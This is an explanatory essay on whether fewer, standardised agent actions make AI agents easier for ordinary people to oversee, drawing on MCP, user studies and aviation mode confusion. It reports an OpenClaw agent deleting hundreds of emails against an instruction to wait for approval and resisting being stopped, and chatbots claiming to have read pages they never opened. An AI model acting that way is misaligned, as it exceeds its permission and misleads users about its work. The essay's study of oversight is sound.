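# Does a smaller, standardised action space make AI agents easier for ordinary people to oversee?

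## What does it mean to limit and standardise what an agent can do?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by acting in other software. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot could only draft. Companies now market agents to ordinary people for jobs such as sorting mail, booking travel and paying bills. Ordinary people here means users without professional training in software or in the automation they supervise. They are often the only people who can notice when a job goes wrong. Supervision might be easier if agents could take fewer kinds of action and each action looked and worked the same in every service.

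The word "agent" is used for several kinds of product. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed 102 products sold as agents and found some that operate other software for the user, some that produce documents or websites, and some that analyse information and make recommendations. Limits on action matter most for products that operate other software, because their mistakes can take effect before anyone has seen them.

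In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and, according to Krebs on Security (2026), is most useful when it can reach everything, including the owner's inbox, calendar, programs, web browser and chat. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was far larger. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, which draws on Yue's posts, reports that the real inbox overfilled the model's context window, the text a model can take into account at once, and that OpenClaw compressed the earlier part of the session to make room. Yue said the compression removed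 her instruction. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, and when messages from her phone failed to stop it, she had to run to the computer and kill the processes by hand.

Yue's own diagnosis is that the agent lost the instruction, but she allowed that she might also have missed a "be proactive" line when she earlier removed every one she could find from the agent's files. On either explanation, the rule about waiting for approval existed only as one sentence among thousands in the model's input, and a model may follow such a sentence, misread it or lose it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) draws the same lesson from the case, that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. After the deletions, the agent produced a message stating that it had saved the rule to its memory as a hard rule, but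 a rule saved that way is still only text that the model may not follow.

An enforced limit is built into software outside the model and applies regardless of what the model's input contains. Gmail, for example, has several levels of access that an outside program can request. One lets the program only view messages and settings. Another lets it read, write and send mail, but not permanently delete anything without first moving it to the trash. Only the widest level allows immediate, permanent deletion. If Yue's agent had reached her mail only through the view-only level, her emails would have stayed where they were even if it lost the instruction. This protection fails if the agent also controls a browser signed in to the same account, because it can click the delete button there.

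OpenClaw can enforce some limits itself. *Policy as code* describes a read-only mode that removes the program's own tools for changing files, and a tool policy in which a denial overrides any permission. For a single trusted owner, though, OpenClaw lets commands run without approval unless the owner tightens the setting. Both descriptions were written after the incident, so they are not evidence of how Yue had configured OpenClaw.

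### Tools and the action space

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and a description of the current state, then produces an action, such as reading a message or cancelling a booking. Other software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model produces the next action. A tool is a named operation that software offers to the agent, with blanks for the agent to fill in. For example, "send email" has blanks for recipient, subject and text. The action space is the set of all actions the agent can take.

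Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to services. At the July 2026 release, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tools, describes how the application running the model requests a list of tools from a service. For each tool, the service returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a formal description of the inputs it takes, sometimes with a friendlier title for display. The application passes this list to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The application then sends the completed call to the service, which runs it and returns a result. The list can change while the agent is running. The specification recommends, but does not require, that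 a human always be able to deny a call.

MCP standardises how a service offers a tool but leaves the tool itself to its developer, so agents' actions are not yet standardised. Tool names need to be unique only within one service, so two services may each offer a tool named `search` that searches different things. Yan points out that no central authority checks that a tool's name and description cover everything the tool does.

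An agent can also reach a service without ready-made tools. It can control a browser or a whole screen, clicking and typing as a person would, or write commands for a command line, the text interface programmers use to operate a computer. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) combines all three methods in one action space, which includes clicks and keystrokes, an action that runs a command, and an action that calls an outside service by filling in structured blanks. It also includes an "ask user" action for requesting missing information and for getting confirmation before payments and other consequential steps.

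A supervisor can learn much more from an agent's actions under some of the three kinds of access than under others. A "send email" call with the blanks filled in shows most of what the supervisor needs to know. A click at a given point on the screen may open a newsletter or pay an invoice, depending on what the screen shows at that moment. An agent limited to clicking, typing and scrolling has a small action space that is the same on every website, but a list of its actions is nearly useless to the person watching. The command line is a more extreme case, since it offers a single action whose effects have almost no limit. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) notes that commands give the agent cleaner feedback than screenshots do, but are far more consequential and harder to reverse.

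The number of actions on a list is a poor measure of how limited an agent is. Granularity also matters, meaning how much one action covers, from a single keystroke to "book the trip". So does how much people can tell about an action's effect from its name.

Builders choose among these options mostly for reasons that have little to do with supervision. *CUAWright* (2026) makes the terminal command the agent's only primary action, citing earlier work in which agents that wrote commands did better on business software than agents that used screens or MCP tools. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test suite for agents that operate computers, offers both free-form code for moving the mouse and pressing keys and a finite list of actions with blanks to fill in. It justifies the finite list on the grounds that it makes training easier, the model's output easier to control and scores comparable across devices. A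 list designed for those purposes may or may not suit a person trying to follow what the agent is doing.

### Four changes that go under one name

"Limiting what the agent can do" can refer to at least four changes. Suppose an assistant handles a user's email, calendar and payments through twelve tools. It can search, read, draft, send, trash and permanently delete emails; look up, add and remove calendar events; and add a payee, make a payment and cancel a payment. The tool names follow each service's own conventions, so moving a message to trash is `trash_message`, removing an event is `events_remove` and cancelling a payment is `txn_void`.

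Restricting an agent means removing some of the actions it can take. If the assistant loses its tools for permanent deletion, adding a payee and paying, it has nine left. It can no longer permanently empty the mailbox or send money, even when the user isn't looking, but the names of the remaining tools are as cryptic as before.

Standardisation keeps all twelve tools but gives the same action the same name, effect and display everywhere. The effect is the hardest of these to standardise. In this example, `trash_message` keeps a recoverable copy, `events_remove` erases the event and emails every guest, and `txn_void` works only until the bank has processed the payment. Labelling all three "Delete" would hide these differences, which could well be worse than having three odd names. To standardise them properly, the services would have to change what the operations do, for example by making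 every deletion reversible for thirty days.

MCP already has a small standard vocabulary of four yes-or-no labels. A service can attach them to a tool to show whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating it is safe, and whether it reaches outside its own closed setting. A March post on these labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes three limits. The labels are optional, and many services leave them out. They are only hints, so a dishonest service can mark a tool as read-only and still use it to delete files. No application at the time displayed them as context in its approval prompts, so ordinary people had little chance to benefit from them.

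A higher-level description changes what the user sees but not what the assistant can do. To move a meeting, the assistant might read a message, look up Thursday, remove one event, add another and send a note to the guests. The screen could show those five steps or just "Moved your meeting with Dana to Friday." The short line is easier to read, but it omits that six guests received an email. Descriptions can also group actions by consequence, as Yan does with four plain categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. If the service instead replaced the five tools with a single "move meeting" tool, the assistant could no longer remove an event without adding a new one, so the change would limit the assistant's actions as well as simplify their description.

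Asking permission also leaves the twelve tools in place, but the software stops for the user's approval before running some of them. A prompt might read "Pay $240 to Northside Plumbing?", and its usefulness depends on how well people answer such questions. The user can instead set a rule in advance that allows, forbids or requires approval for a whole kind of action. A rule that forbids all payments is a restriction, but one that requires approval for each payment is not, because the user can still allow any of them.

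Real products combine these changes. An app that drops half its tools will usually also rename the rest and redesign the approval screen. If its users then supervise the agent better, the improvement might come from the smaller action space, or entirely from the clearer wording, which takes away none of the agent's abilities.

### Three outcomes and how to measure them

How easily people can oversee an agent depends partly on their mental model of it, which is their working picture of what it can do and what it will do next. To measure that model's accuracy, a researcher describes situations, asks for predictions (can the agent cancel this payment? what will it do after reading this message?) and compares the answers with what the agent actually can do and does. Asking people how well they understand the agent measures their confidence instead. Someone guessing blindly among twelve possible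 next actions is right about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent among three. A fair comparison of large and small action spaces therefore has to subtract the gain that comes from guessing among fewer options.

Error detection means noticing a wrong or unwanted action, and measuring it takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong actions that the person stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of good actions that the person stops. Say the assistant proposes 100 actions in a month, of which 10 are wrong and 90 are good. Four users might respond like this:

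| User | Wrong actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each action | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 80% | 10% |
| Blocks everything | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 50% | 50% |

Judged by hit rate alone, the user who blocks everything is the best supervisor of the four, even though their assistant does nothing. The gap between the two rates measures how well a user tells good actions from bad, and it is 70 points for the careful user and zero for the other three. Counting correct decisions is also misleading, because the user who approves everything is right 90 times out of 100 and the careful user only 89.

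Yan uses a similar pair of measures. One is the share of overreach that gets blocked, where overreach means an action that goes beyond the user's task. The other is the share of required actions that the agent completes, which falls when legitimate actions are refused. Mistakes within the task, such as sending the right email to the wrong Dana, don't count as overreach.

Restricting an agent's actions can lower the hit rate even when the user oversees it equally well. Suppose four of the ten wrong actions were permanent deletions, and the careful user caught all four. If permanent deletion is removed from the action space, six wrong actions remain, and the user catches four of them. The hit rate drops from 80 to 67 per cent, although the user is as alert as before and the same two mistakes get through. A study of restriction should therefore also report how many harmful actions took place.

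Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's work when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It is measured much like error detection, except that the person usually judges a finished piece of work or decides whether to hand the job over at all. A researcher can give people completed jobs, some with planted faults, and count how often they accept faulty work (over-reliance) and reject sound work (under-reliance). A person can rely on an agent appropriately while catching few errors along the way, for example by always redoing the expense claims because the agent is known to do them badly. Questionnaires about trust are not enough to measure appropriate reliance, because more trust is an improvement only where the agent is reliable.

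### The hypothesis

The strongest form of the hypothesis is that, with the same model, tasks and permission screen, ordinary people will oversee an agent better when it has few actions, each with one name, one effect and one display everywhere. They will predict its behaviour more accurately, distinguish its good actions from its bad ones more reliably, and rely on it more appropriately. The agent will still be able to do most of what they want. To show that the action space causes the improvement, the small, uniform set must also outperform the original large set with equally clear descriptions.

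There are decent reasons to expect a smaller, standardised set of actions to make an agent easier to oversee. A user can read a list of ten actions before starting, but will not read a list of four hundred. If "delete" has the same effect everywhere, a user who has learned what it does in email also knows what it does in the calendar. Standardisation should therefore improve users' understanding of the agent most in services where they have never watched it work.

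An unwanted action should be easier to notice when there are few kinds of action and each always looks the same. Users should also no longer have to work out whether `events_remove` will email the guests, so they can concentrate on whether they wanted the action, which no software can fully settle for them.

Enforced limits may help users judge when to rely on an assistant. A user who knows that the assistant cannot make payments can let it manage the calendar unsupervised and check only outgoing mail. Yue, however, was relying on an instruction that the software could drop. By her own account, weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident.

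## Do people predict an agent better when its actions are few or described in everyday terms?

A list of an agent's actions shows people what it can do, but helps them predict what it will do next only by ruling out actions that aren't on the list. Experiments with simple games suggest that everyday descriptions help people work out what an agent can do, but that people can know every action open to an agent and still predict its next one badly.

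### Five keys or six capabilities

In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2022) varied how they described an agent's actions to people, but kept the agent the same. The agent plays a small video game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero, Link, has to defeat a monster called Ganon, collect a key and leave through a door. It controls Link with five keyboard keys. Four turn him or move him one square, and the fifth defeats Ganon, picks up the key or opens the door, depending on where Link stands and which way he faces.

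One group of participants read a description of each key. Pressing W, for instance, moves Link up a square if he already faces up and nothing blocks him, but only turns him if he faces another way. The other group read about six capabilities: going next to Ganon, going next to the key, going next to the door, defeating Ganon, picking up the key and opening the door. Each description stated when the program could use the capability and what would change afterwards.

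An algorithm derived those six descriptions from the program's behaviour, using a vocabulary of seven facts that a player would recognise, such as whether Ganon is alive, whether Link has the key and what is next to what. The algorithm first gives the program random tasks and records each state of the game. It then translates the states into the vocabulary, drops consecutive duplicates and treats each remaining change from one state to the next as a possible capability. For example, a change from "Ganon is alive" to "Ganon is defeated" becomes a candidate for "defeat Ganon". Finally, the algorithm merges candidates that differ only in the squares or objects involved.

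Recordings alone are not enough to determine which conditions a capability needs, so the algorithm also tests whether the program can get from one situation to another in a simulator. For example, if the program can defeat a living Ganon from the next square, the algorithm discards any description that requires Ganon to be dead already. Verma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the program can bring about the effect stated in a finished description whenever its conditions hold. These are strong assumptions, because every action must always have the same result and the whole state of the game must be visible. Neither assumption holds for an agent that works with other people's mail servers and websites.

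The researchers recruited 108 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and split them evenly into a keystroke group and a capability group. They excluded anyone who failed a check question that had the answer printed in it, which left 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. Participants first picked a short name for each key or capability from a list, and the survey used those names from then on. They then saw five pairs of pictures of the game. For each pair, they chose from five options the sequence that would take Link from the first picture to the second.

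The capability group got more answers right and took less time, and the difference in time was statistically significant on all five questions. Verma and colleagues chart both results without giving exact figures. They report no significance test for accuracy, so the evidence that everyday descriptions make people faster is stronger than the evidence that they make people more accurate.

The program had the same powers in both groups, so this experiment tests the effect of describing those powers differently and doesn't test the effect of restricting them. The group that did better had the longer list, with six items against five. The longer list helped because each capability on it covered what a player would think of as one step. This result counts against the idea that a short list is easy to follow simply because it is short.

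Some of the capability group's advantage probably comes from the form of the questions. An answer in keystrokes could run to ten or more moves, such as up, up, right, right, up, and participants had to trace each one across the grid. The capability group had much less to trace. People reading an agent's log would face a similar difference, but it made the keystroke questions harder. Participants also had to say only which sequence would work, not which one the program would choose.

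Coarse descriptions can also mislead people. When participants named the capabilities, all 43 chose the intended name for four of the six, but 16 per cent took the description of picking up the key to mean breaking it. A more serious problem is that a description built from a fixed vocabulary can include only what the vocabulary covers. "Go next to the key" leaves out Link's route, which rarely matters in this game. In the earlier example, the description of the assistant moving a meeting left out an email to six guests. If the vocabulary has no term for "other people receive a message", no capability description will include that fact, however carefully an algorithm tests the agent.

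### Four choices and still surprised

Predicting what an agent will do next is harder, even when it has very few choices. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, asked 124 students at Oregon State University to predict an agent's actions in a game. None of the students was studying computer science or had taken a course in AI. But about half studied engineering and more than three-quarters had played at least ten hours of strategy games, so they were probably more comfortable with the task than most people would be.

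The researchers built their own game to keep the action space small. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions, and people watching such games in earlier research became so absorbed that they missed the events the researchers wanted to ask about. In the new game, the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map divided into quarters, and on each turn it must attack one of four objects. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its friends. The agent learned to play from 30,000 practice games.

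Before each of 14 turns, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw what it did. The control group saw nothing else. A second group also saw heat maps showing which parts of the game had most affected the agent's calculation. A third saw bars that divided the score the agent expected from each possible attack into six kinds of gain and loss, such as damage to enemy forts. The fourth group saw both the maps and the bars. At the end, everyone wrote a description of how the agent worked, which the researchers marked against a list of the principles it followed.

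People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group, but no group predicted best throughout the game. On four of the 14 turns, at least 75 per cent of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. On four other turns, no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. There is also no evidence that any group improved during the game, although participants saw the agent's actual choice after every prediction.

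Many participants expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly city. One explained that "you need to save your territory first". The agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy on the map. It had learned from six kinds of gain and loss, none of which rewarded destroying a tank. On one of these turns, more than three-quarters of participants predicted wrongly. Participants also struggled when the agent picked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. In each case they knew all four choices but not how the agent weighed them, and many assumed it would do what a sensible person would do.

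In one of the easiest turns, the map held a single enemy, and nearly everyone predicted the agent's attack correctly. The agent could still attack four objects, but only one made sense as a target. So the number of plausible actions may matter more to prediction than the number of possible ones. Removing an assistant's ability to delete the whole calendar protects the user from a disaster, but it hardly makes the assistant more predictable if it was never likely to do that. Removing either "reply" or "reply to all" would help prediction more, because the assistant could plausibly use either.

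The experiment also hints that having fewer actions helps indirectly, by leaving less to explain. Each possible attack had its own six bars, so the explanations grew with the number of choices. Even with four choices, people in the fourth group faced 24 bars, each with five heat maps. On three turns this group made the worst predictions and the control group made the best, and some participants complained that they could not work out which factors mattered. With forty choices, explanations of this kind would be unreadable. However, Anderson and colleagues did not test a larger action space, and they caution that their results might not carry over to one.

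Neither Verma and colleagues nor Anderson and colleagues varied the number of actions an agent had, so neither directly tested whether having fewer actions makes an agent easier to predict. A direct test would give two groups the same assistant, with ten tools for one group and forty for the other, all described equally clearly. Both groups would predict the assistant's next action in situations that either version can handle, choosing from the same number of answers so that guessing is equally easy. Two more groups could see the same tools under cryptic names. Comparing the four groups would show how much of any improvement came from having fewer tools and how much came from the wording.

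### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A larger set of experiments varied how many facts a model uses, rather than how many actions it can take. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) showed people a model that estimates apartment prices. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either its inner workings (a "clear" model) or only its estimates (a "black box"). The experiments had 3,800 participants in total, and the researchers registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

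Both versions of the model missed the actual price by about 21 per cent on average on the twelve test apartments for which *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* lists an error. A difference in how people handled the two versions is therefore unlikely to come from one being more accurate than the other.

As expected, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its estimates. This is the most encouraging result so far for the idea that a system is easier to predict when there is less to understand. However, the researchers did not find that these participants followed the model's estimates more closely, and people who saw a clear model were worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes.

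Such mistakes could be very large. The two-input model valued one test apartment at $1.19 million and the eight-input model valued it at about $1.1 million, but its actual price was $649,000. A person can find such a figure odd for a modest apartment without understanding the model. The researchers suggest that participants who could see the workings had too much information to deal with. If so, following the calculation left them less attention for judging whether the answer was reasonable.

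The harm in this result comes from showing people the model's workings, so it does not show that simple systems make people careless. For agents, the risk is that a screen showing every step may help users learn what the agent does while distracting them from a bad payment. The evidence is indirect, because a model with two inputs still only produces a price. Cutting an agent's tools from forty to ten changes what it can do, and the apartment experiments tested no comparable change.

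Still, there is a general reason why a person can be good at predicting an agent but bad at catching its mistakes, or the reverse. People predict an agent by applying its way of working to the case at hand, but to catch a mistake they have to compare its action with what ought to happen, which takes knowledge from outside the agent.

Suppose an assistant pays every invoice on the day it arrives. Ten arrive in a month, and one is a duplicate of a $240 plumbing bill already paid. A user who knows how the assistant works will predict all ten payments correctly, but unless they happen to remember the first bill, they will miss the duplicate and have a hit rate of zero. Another user may have no idea how the assistant decides what to pay and still spot the second $240 payment on a bank statement.

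Being able to predict an agent helps people notice mistakes that break its routine. If an assistant has always asked before paying a new company and one day does not, a user who knows the routine has a reason to look closer. The user has no such reason when a mistake follows the routine, and the more reliably the agent repeats the mistake, the more normal it looks. A small, uniform set of actions might therefore help users spot unusual actions but do little to help them spot ordinary actions with the wrong details.

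### A limit that users cannot see

In both games, the researchers told participants what the agent could do. People who use real assistants mostly have to find out for themselves, and may not learn of a limit for years. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) studied logs from a free public chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models between April 2023 and May 2024. Its software gave the model no tools, so it could only reply with text and could not open web pages, run programs, receive files or look up earlier conversations.

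The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations that contained Python code, then checked the flagged ones by hand. After removing duplicates and conversations in other languages, they had 754. In 450 of these, the user made a request that assumed an ability the assistant lacked. The six most common assumptions are listed below. Some conversations count towards more than one.

| What the request assumed | A typical request | Conversations |
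|---|---|---|
| Opening web pages | Read the documentation at this link | 221 |
| Calculating like a calculator | Work out this integral | 85 |
| Running programs | Run this code and see if it works | 84 |
| Producing pictures, plots or sound | Draw a graph of this function | 62 |
| Remembering earlier conversations | Repeat what I told you last time | 8 |
| Using the person's own computer | Copy the code to my clipboard | 7 |

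Users often did not learn of a limit when they reached it, because the model did not reliably tell them that it could not do what they had asked. Only about a quarter of the conversations about web pages contained an explicit statement that the assistant lacked some ability. In others the model answered as though it had opened the page, in one case offering "key points from the linked website". Another user gave it a link to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse the data. The model made up names for some of the columns, and when the program crashed, it advised the user to check that those columns existed. O'Brien and colleagues found that, among the most common misunderstandings, explicit refusals were rarest where the model could most easily make up an answer.

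These logs are indirect evidence of what people believed. Some users may have been testing the chatbot, and the researchers looked only for misunderstandings that leave a clear trace in a request, so the 450 conversations are weak evidence of how common misunderstandings are overall. The users were anonymous, but they were asking about code, so they were perhaps more technical than the average person, and ordinary people would probably not have done better. Many assistants can now open web pages and run programs, so several of these mistakes are out of date. It is still hard to tell what an assistant can do, because abilities differ between products, versions and subscription levels while the text box looks much the same.

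People who use newer agents have similar trouble. Besides reviewing products, Shome and colleagues watched 31 people try two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. None had used an agent before, although 20 used generative AI daily or almost daily. Each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

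Participants both underestimated and overestimated the agents. One thought they would have to supply the material for the slides and was pleased when the agent did the research itself. Others asked Operator for slides, received a request to take control of its browser and sign in to Google Slides, and thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. Some hesitated over what to ask because they could not tell what an instruction would set off, which the researchers call "prompt gambling". Participants learned what an agent could do by trial and error, and what they learned was limited to the task they had tried.

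Seeing the agent's actions did not necessarily help. Manus displays a running log, and one participant could not tell whether lines such as "scrolling down" and "clicking element" were technical jargon or signs of a fault. These labels are short and come from a small set that is the same on every website, but they describe the work at the level of keystrokes, a level of description that served people badly in the Zelda experiment. Other participants saw the agents write web code to build their slides, and one who found the code unfamiliar doubted that it would ever produce slides.

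Participants also had trouble recognising failures. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operating error, and Operator generally froze without a message when this happened. Some blamed the website, their computer's security settings or their own ignorance. Even so, average usability ratings mostly fell in the range the researchers label good or excellent, so satisfaction with an agent is a poor guide to whether someone understands it. Shome and colleagues compared two finished products without varying the actions or their descriptions, so their study documents the problem but doesn't show which change would fix it.

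One proposed remedy is to show the agent's limits on the screen. *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "visible action space", based on a study in which 22 pairs of people from the general public played a game. In the game, an AI program balanced a pole on a cart that could move only left or right. One player could change the size and position of two circles that influenced the cart, and the other could see the gates the cart had to pass, so they had to talk to each other to score. Neither player was told what the circles did.

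Within half an hour, 14 of the 22 pairs had learned to steer the cart well enough to pass gates deliberately. Many of them succeeded despite wrongly believing that the circles pushed the cart away. The circles actually attracted the cart, and the program then moved it in the opposite direction to keep the pole upright. Seven pairs averaged less than one gate in a row, even though the cart could move in only two directions.

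Boulard and colleagues credit part of the success to players seeing the edges of the screen, beyond which the cart was lost, and so knowing where to be careful. That interpretation is reasonable, but every pair could see the edges, so the study cannot show how much seeing them helped. The cart also moved along a line with only two ends, so the study doesn't show how to display the limits of an assistant with access to mail and money. The researchers expect this to be much harder when an agent works in many dimensions.

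The players could also fail many times without consequences, which users of real agents usually can't. People learn an agent's limits from practice only if the practice resembles the real job, and Summer Yue's small test inbox did not.

These studies suggest that a limit enforced by software protects even an owner who has never heard of it, but can improve the owner's predictions only if the owner knows about it. Someone who doesn't know may wait for a reply the assistant could never send, or keep checking for deletions that cannot happen. The limit leaves them with a less capable assistant and doesn't reduce the attention they give it.

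How users learn about the limit also matters. The chatbot logs show why asking the agent is unsafe: the description would come from the same model whose output may include false claims, such as having read a page it never opened. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that assistants should communicate their abilities through some channel other than the conversation. For an agent, the natural source is the software that enforces the restriction, which can display the permitted actions even if the model describes them incorrectly. Where no such list exists, testing what the agent can do, as Verma and colleagues' algorithm does, is a better basis for a description than the agent's own account.

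The display would also have to stay current, because a service can add or withdraw tools while an agent is running, and an owner may allow payments for one afternoon and forget to switch them off. A user who learned last week that the assistant could not pay anyone would then predict its behaviour wrongly today. Even a machine with very few controls can leave people unsure which setting it is in.

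## Why do people lose track of machines that have few controls?

One control can do different things in different modes. In heating mode, turning up a thermostat warms the house, but in cooling mode it only makes the air conditioner run less. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, define a mode as a system's way of behaving. They add that complex systems typically have several parts, each with its own modes, so a person has to keep track of the combination. An assistant with separate settings for mail, calendar and payments, each offering "off", "ask first" and "run freely", has only three controls but 27 combinations.

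Mode confusion means acting as if a machine were in one mode when it is in another. Degani and colleagues say it arises when people mistake which mode the machine is in, do not understand how it behaves in that mode, or cannot predict what the next change of mode will do. Having few controls does not by itself prevent any of these. Much of the evidence comes from airline pilots, who have far more training than ordinary people but also far more to follow than someone using a mail assistant would.

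### One knob for two kinds of descent

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. According to the French accident report, published by the investigation agency BEA, conditions were such that the crew had to rely on their instruments. According to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the crash, investigators concluded from the cockpit recording that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. That is about 800 feet per minute, according to the accident database Aviation Safety Network. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast.

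The autopilot had two descent modes. In one the pilot set an angle in degrees, and in the other a rate in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and small display. Pressing the knob switched between the modes, and turning it set the number. The display left off the last two digits of a descent rate, so a rate of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" and an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3". A label beside the number and each pilot's main flight display showed which mode was active, and the crew had to check one of them to know what the number meant.

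The French commission of investigation never established for certain how the steep descent began, and *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a page by the German research group RVS, also stresses that no definitive account emerged. The commission thought it "quite probable" that the crew had misunderstood the mode, because they forgot to change it or tried and failed, or that they had set the number wrongly. It thought a fault in the control unit "very improbable". Mode confusion is the most likely explanation of the crash, but it was not proven. Within a month of the crash, the French regulator was warning airlines that pilots might confuse the two modes, according to the FAA's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (2022).

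Several other things also had to go wrong. The pilots had planned a different approach and changed to this one at short notice. Both concentrated on lining up with the runway, communicated badly and skipped several required spoken checks. Air Inter had not equipped its A320s with a system that warns of approaching ground. About 30 seconds into the descent the captain said they needed to watch it, and about 15 seconds later the aircraft hit the mountain.

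European certification rules already required the autopilot to indicate its active mode, and the position of the mode button did not count. The A320's label presumably satisfied that rule. After the crash, a change to the display added the two missing zeros, so the same rate now appears as "-3300". Because the two numbers now look different, pilots can tell a rate from an angle without reading a separate label.

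### What twenty airline pilots did not know

A crash shows that people can lose track of a mode, but not how common the underlying gaps in knowledge are. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, looked for such gaps in 20 airline pilots who used the flight management system, a set of computers that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. They had already collected pilots' accounts of being surprised by the system and watched others learn to use it. They designed a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the difficulties they had found.

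Fourteen of the pilots had flown the Boeing 737-300 in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. Each flew beside an instructor, who acted as the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced faults and noted what the pilot did. The researchers asked some questions at quiet moments in the flight, because people often recall a fact when asked in a classroom but fail to think of it in the cockpit.

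Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse in less common situations.

| What the pilot had to do | Pilots who could not |
|---|---|
| Remember to switch off the automatic throttle when abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 15 of 20 |
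| Say at what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 15 of 20 |
| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode late in a landing | 17 of 20 |
| Say what the system does if the pilot asks for too steep a climb | 11 of 20 |
| Explain how the system controls speed in each of two kinds of automatic descent | 11 and 12 of 20 |
| Explain what happens if the signal guiding the descent fails above 1,500 feet, and below it | 46% and 85% |

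In the abandoned take-off, pulling back the levers can have two effects, depending on the plane's speed. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle is still driving the engines to take-off power and pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot switches it off. Above 64 knots, the pilot can simply move the levers by hand. Sixteen pilots described pulling the levers back, reversing the engines and braking, but not switching off the automatic throttle. Thirteen of them did not understand how it worked during take-off. The other three could explain it afterwards but had not used what they knew, a problem that Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. One of the four pilots who got it right was following what he took to be standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

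Pilots made a different kind of mistake with the approach mode. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would switch the mode off, as it would on many household devices. Seven pilots did not know any method that works. A pilot has no time to try one button after another when a controller orders a turn to avoid another aircraft.

A few pilots also took several minutes to notice that the guidance markings had disappeared from the main display, although they were looking straight at it. The system had removed the markings when the guidance signal failed. The designer of an assistant could make the same mistake by showing an "asks first" badge and simply hiding it when the assistant no longer asks.

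Experience helped pilots avoid some mistakes. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target, such as an altitude, and forgot to activate a mode to reach it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. They seemed to expect the system to understand, as a colleague would, that they wanted to reach the new target. But five of the experienced pilots switched on the approach mode without first lowering the altitude setting, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

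People can also have gaps in their knowledge of a machine even after long routine use. The flight management system offered at least five ways to change altitude, and pilots tended to become skilled at a few and avoid the rest. They could go years without meeting a situation that exposed what they had missed. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said after the flight. Sarter and Woods suspect that pilots were overconfident, since earlier surveys had suggested fewer and milder problems.

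The study is limited as evidence about restricting modes. It covered 20 volunteers in situations chosen to expose known weak points, so the percentages do not show how often pilots make mistakes in normal service. It also varied the situation but not the automation. Sarter and Woods recommend reducing "the number and complexity of the modes", but no pilot flew a version with fewer modes, so any improvement from such a change is an inference.

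### Machines that change mode by themselves

A simple device changes mode only when somebody operates it, so its user can keep track by remembering what they last did. Mistakes are usually quick to spot too, as when someone types in capitals by accident and sees it within a word or two. The flight management system changes mode in response to the pilot, but also when it reaches a target or needs to keep the aircraft within safe limits, so the pilot has to follow the state of the flight as well as their own inputs. For example, if a pilot commands a climb so steep that the aircraft would lose too much speed, the system stops following the commanded rate and switches to another mode.

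On a simple device, mode confusion causes harm only if a person does something wrong. When automation changes modes by itself and then runs for a long time, failing to act can also be a mistake that causes harm. The consequences may appear long after the change, when the person has stopped thinking about it.

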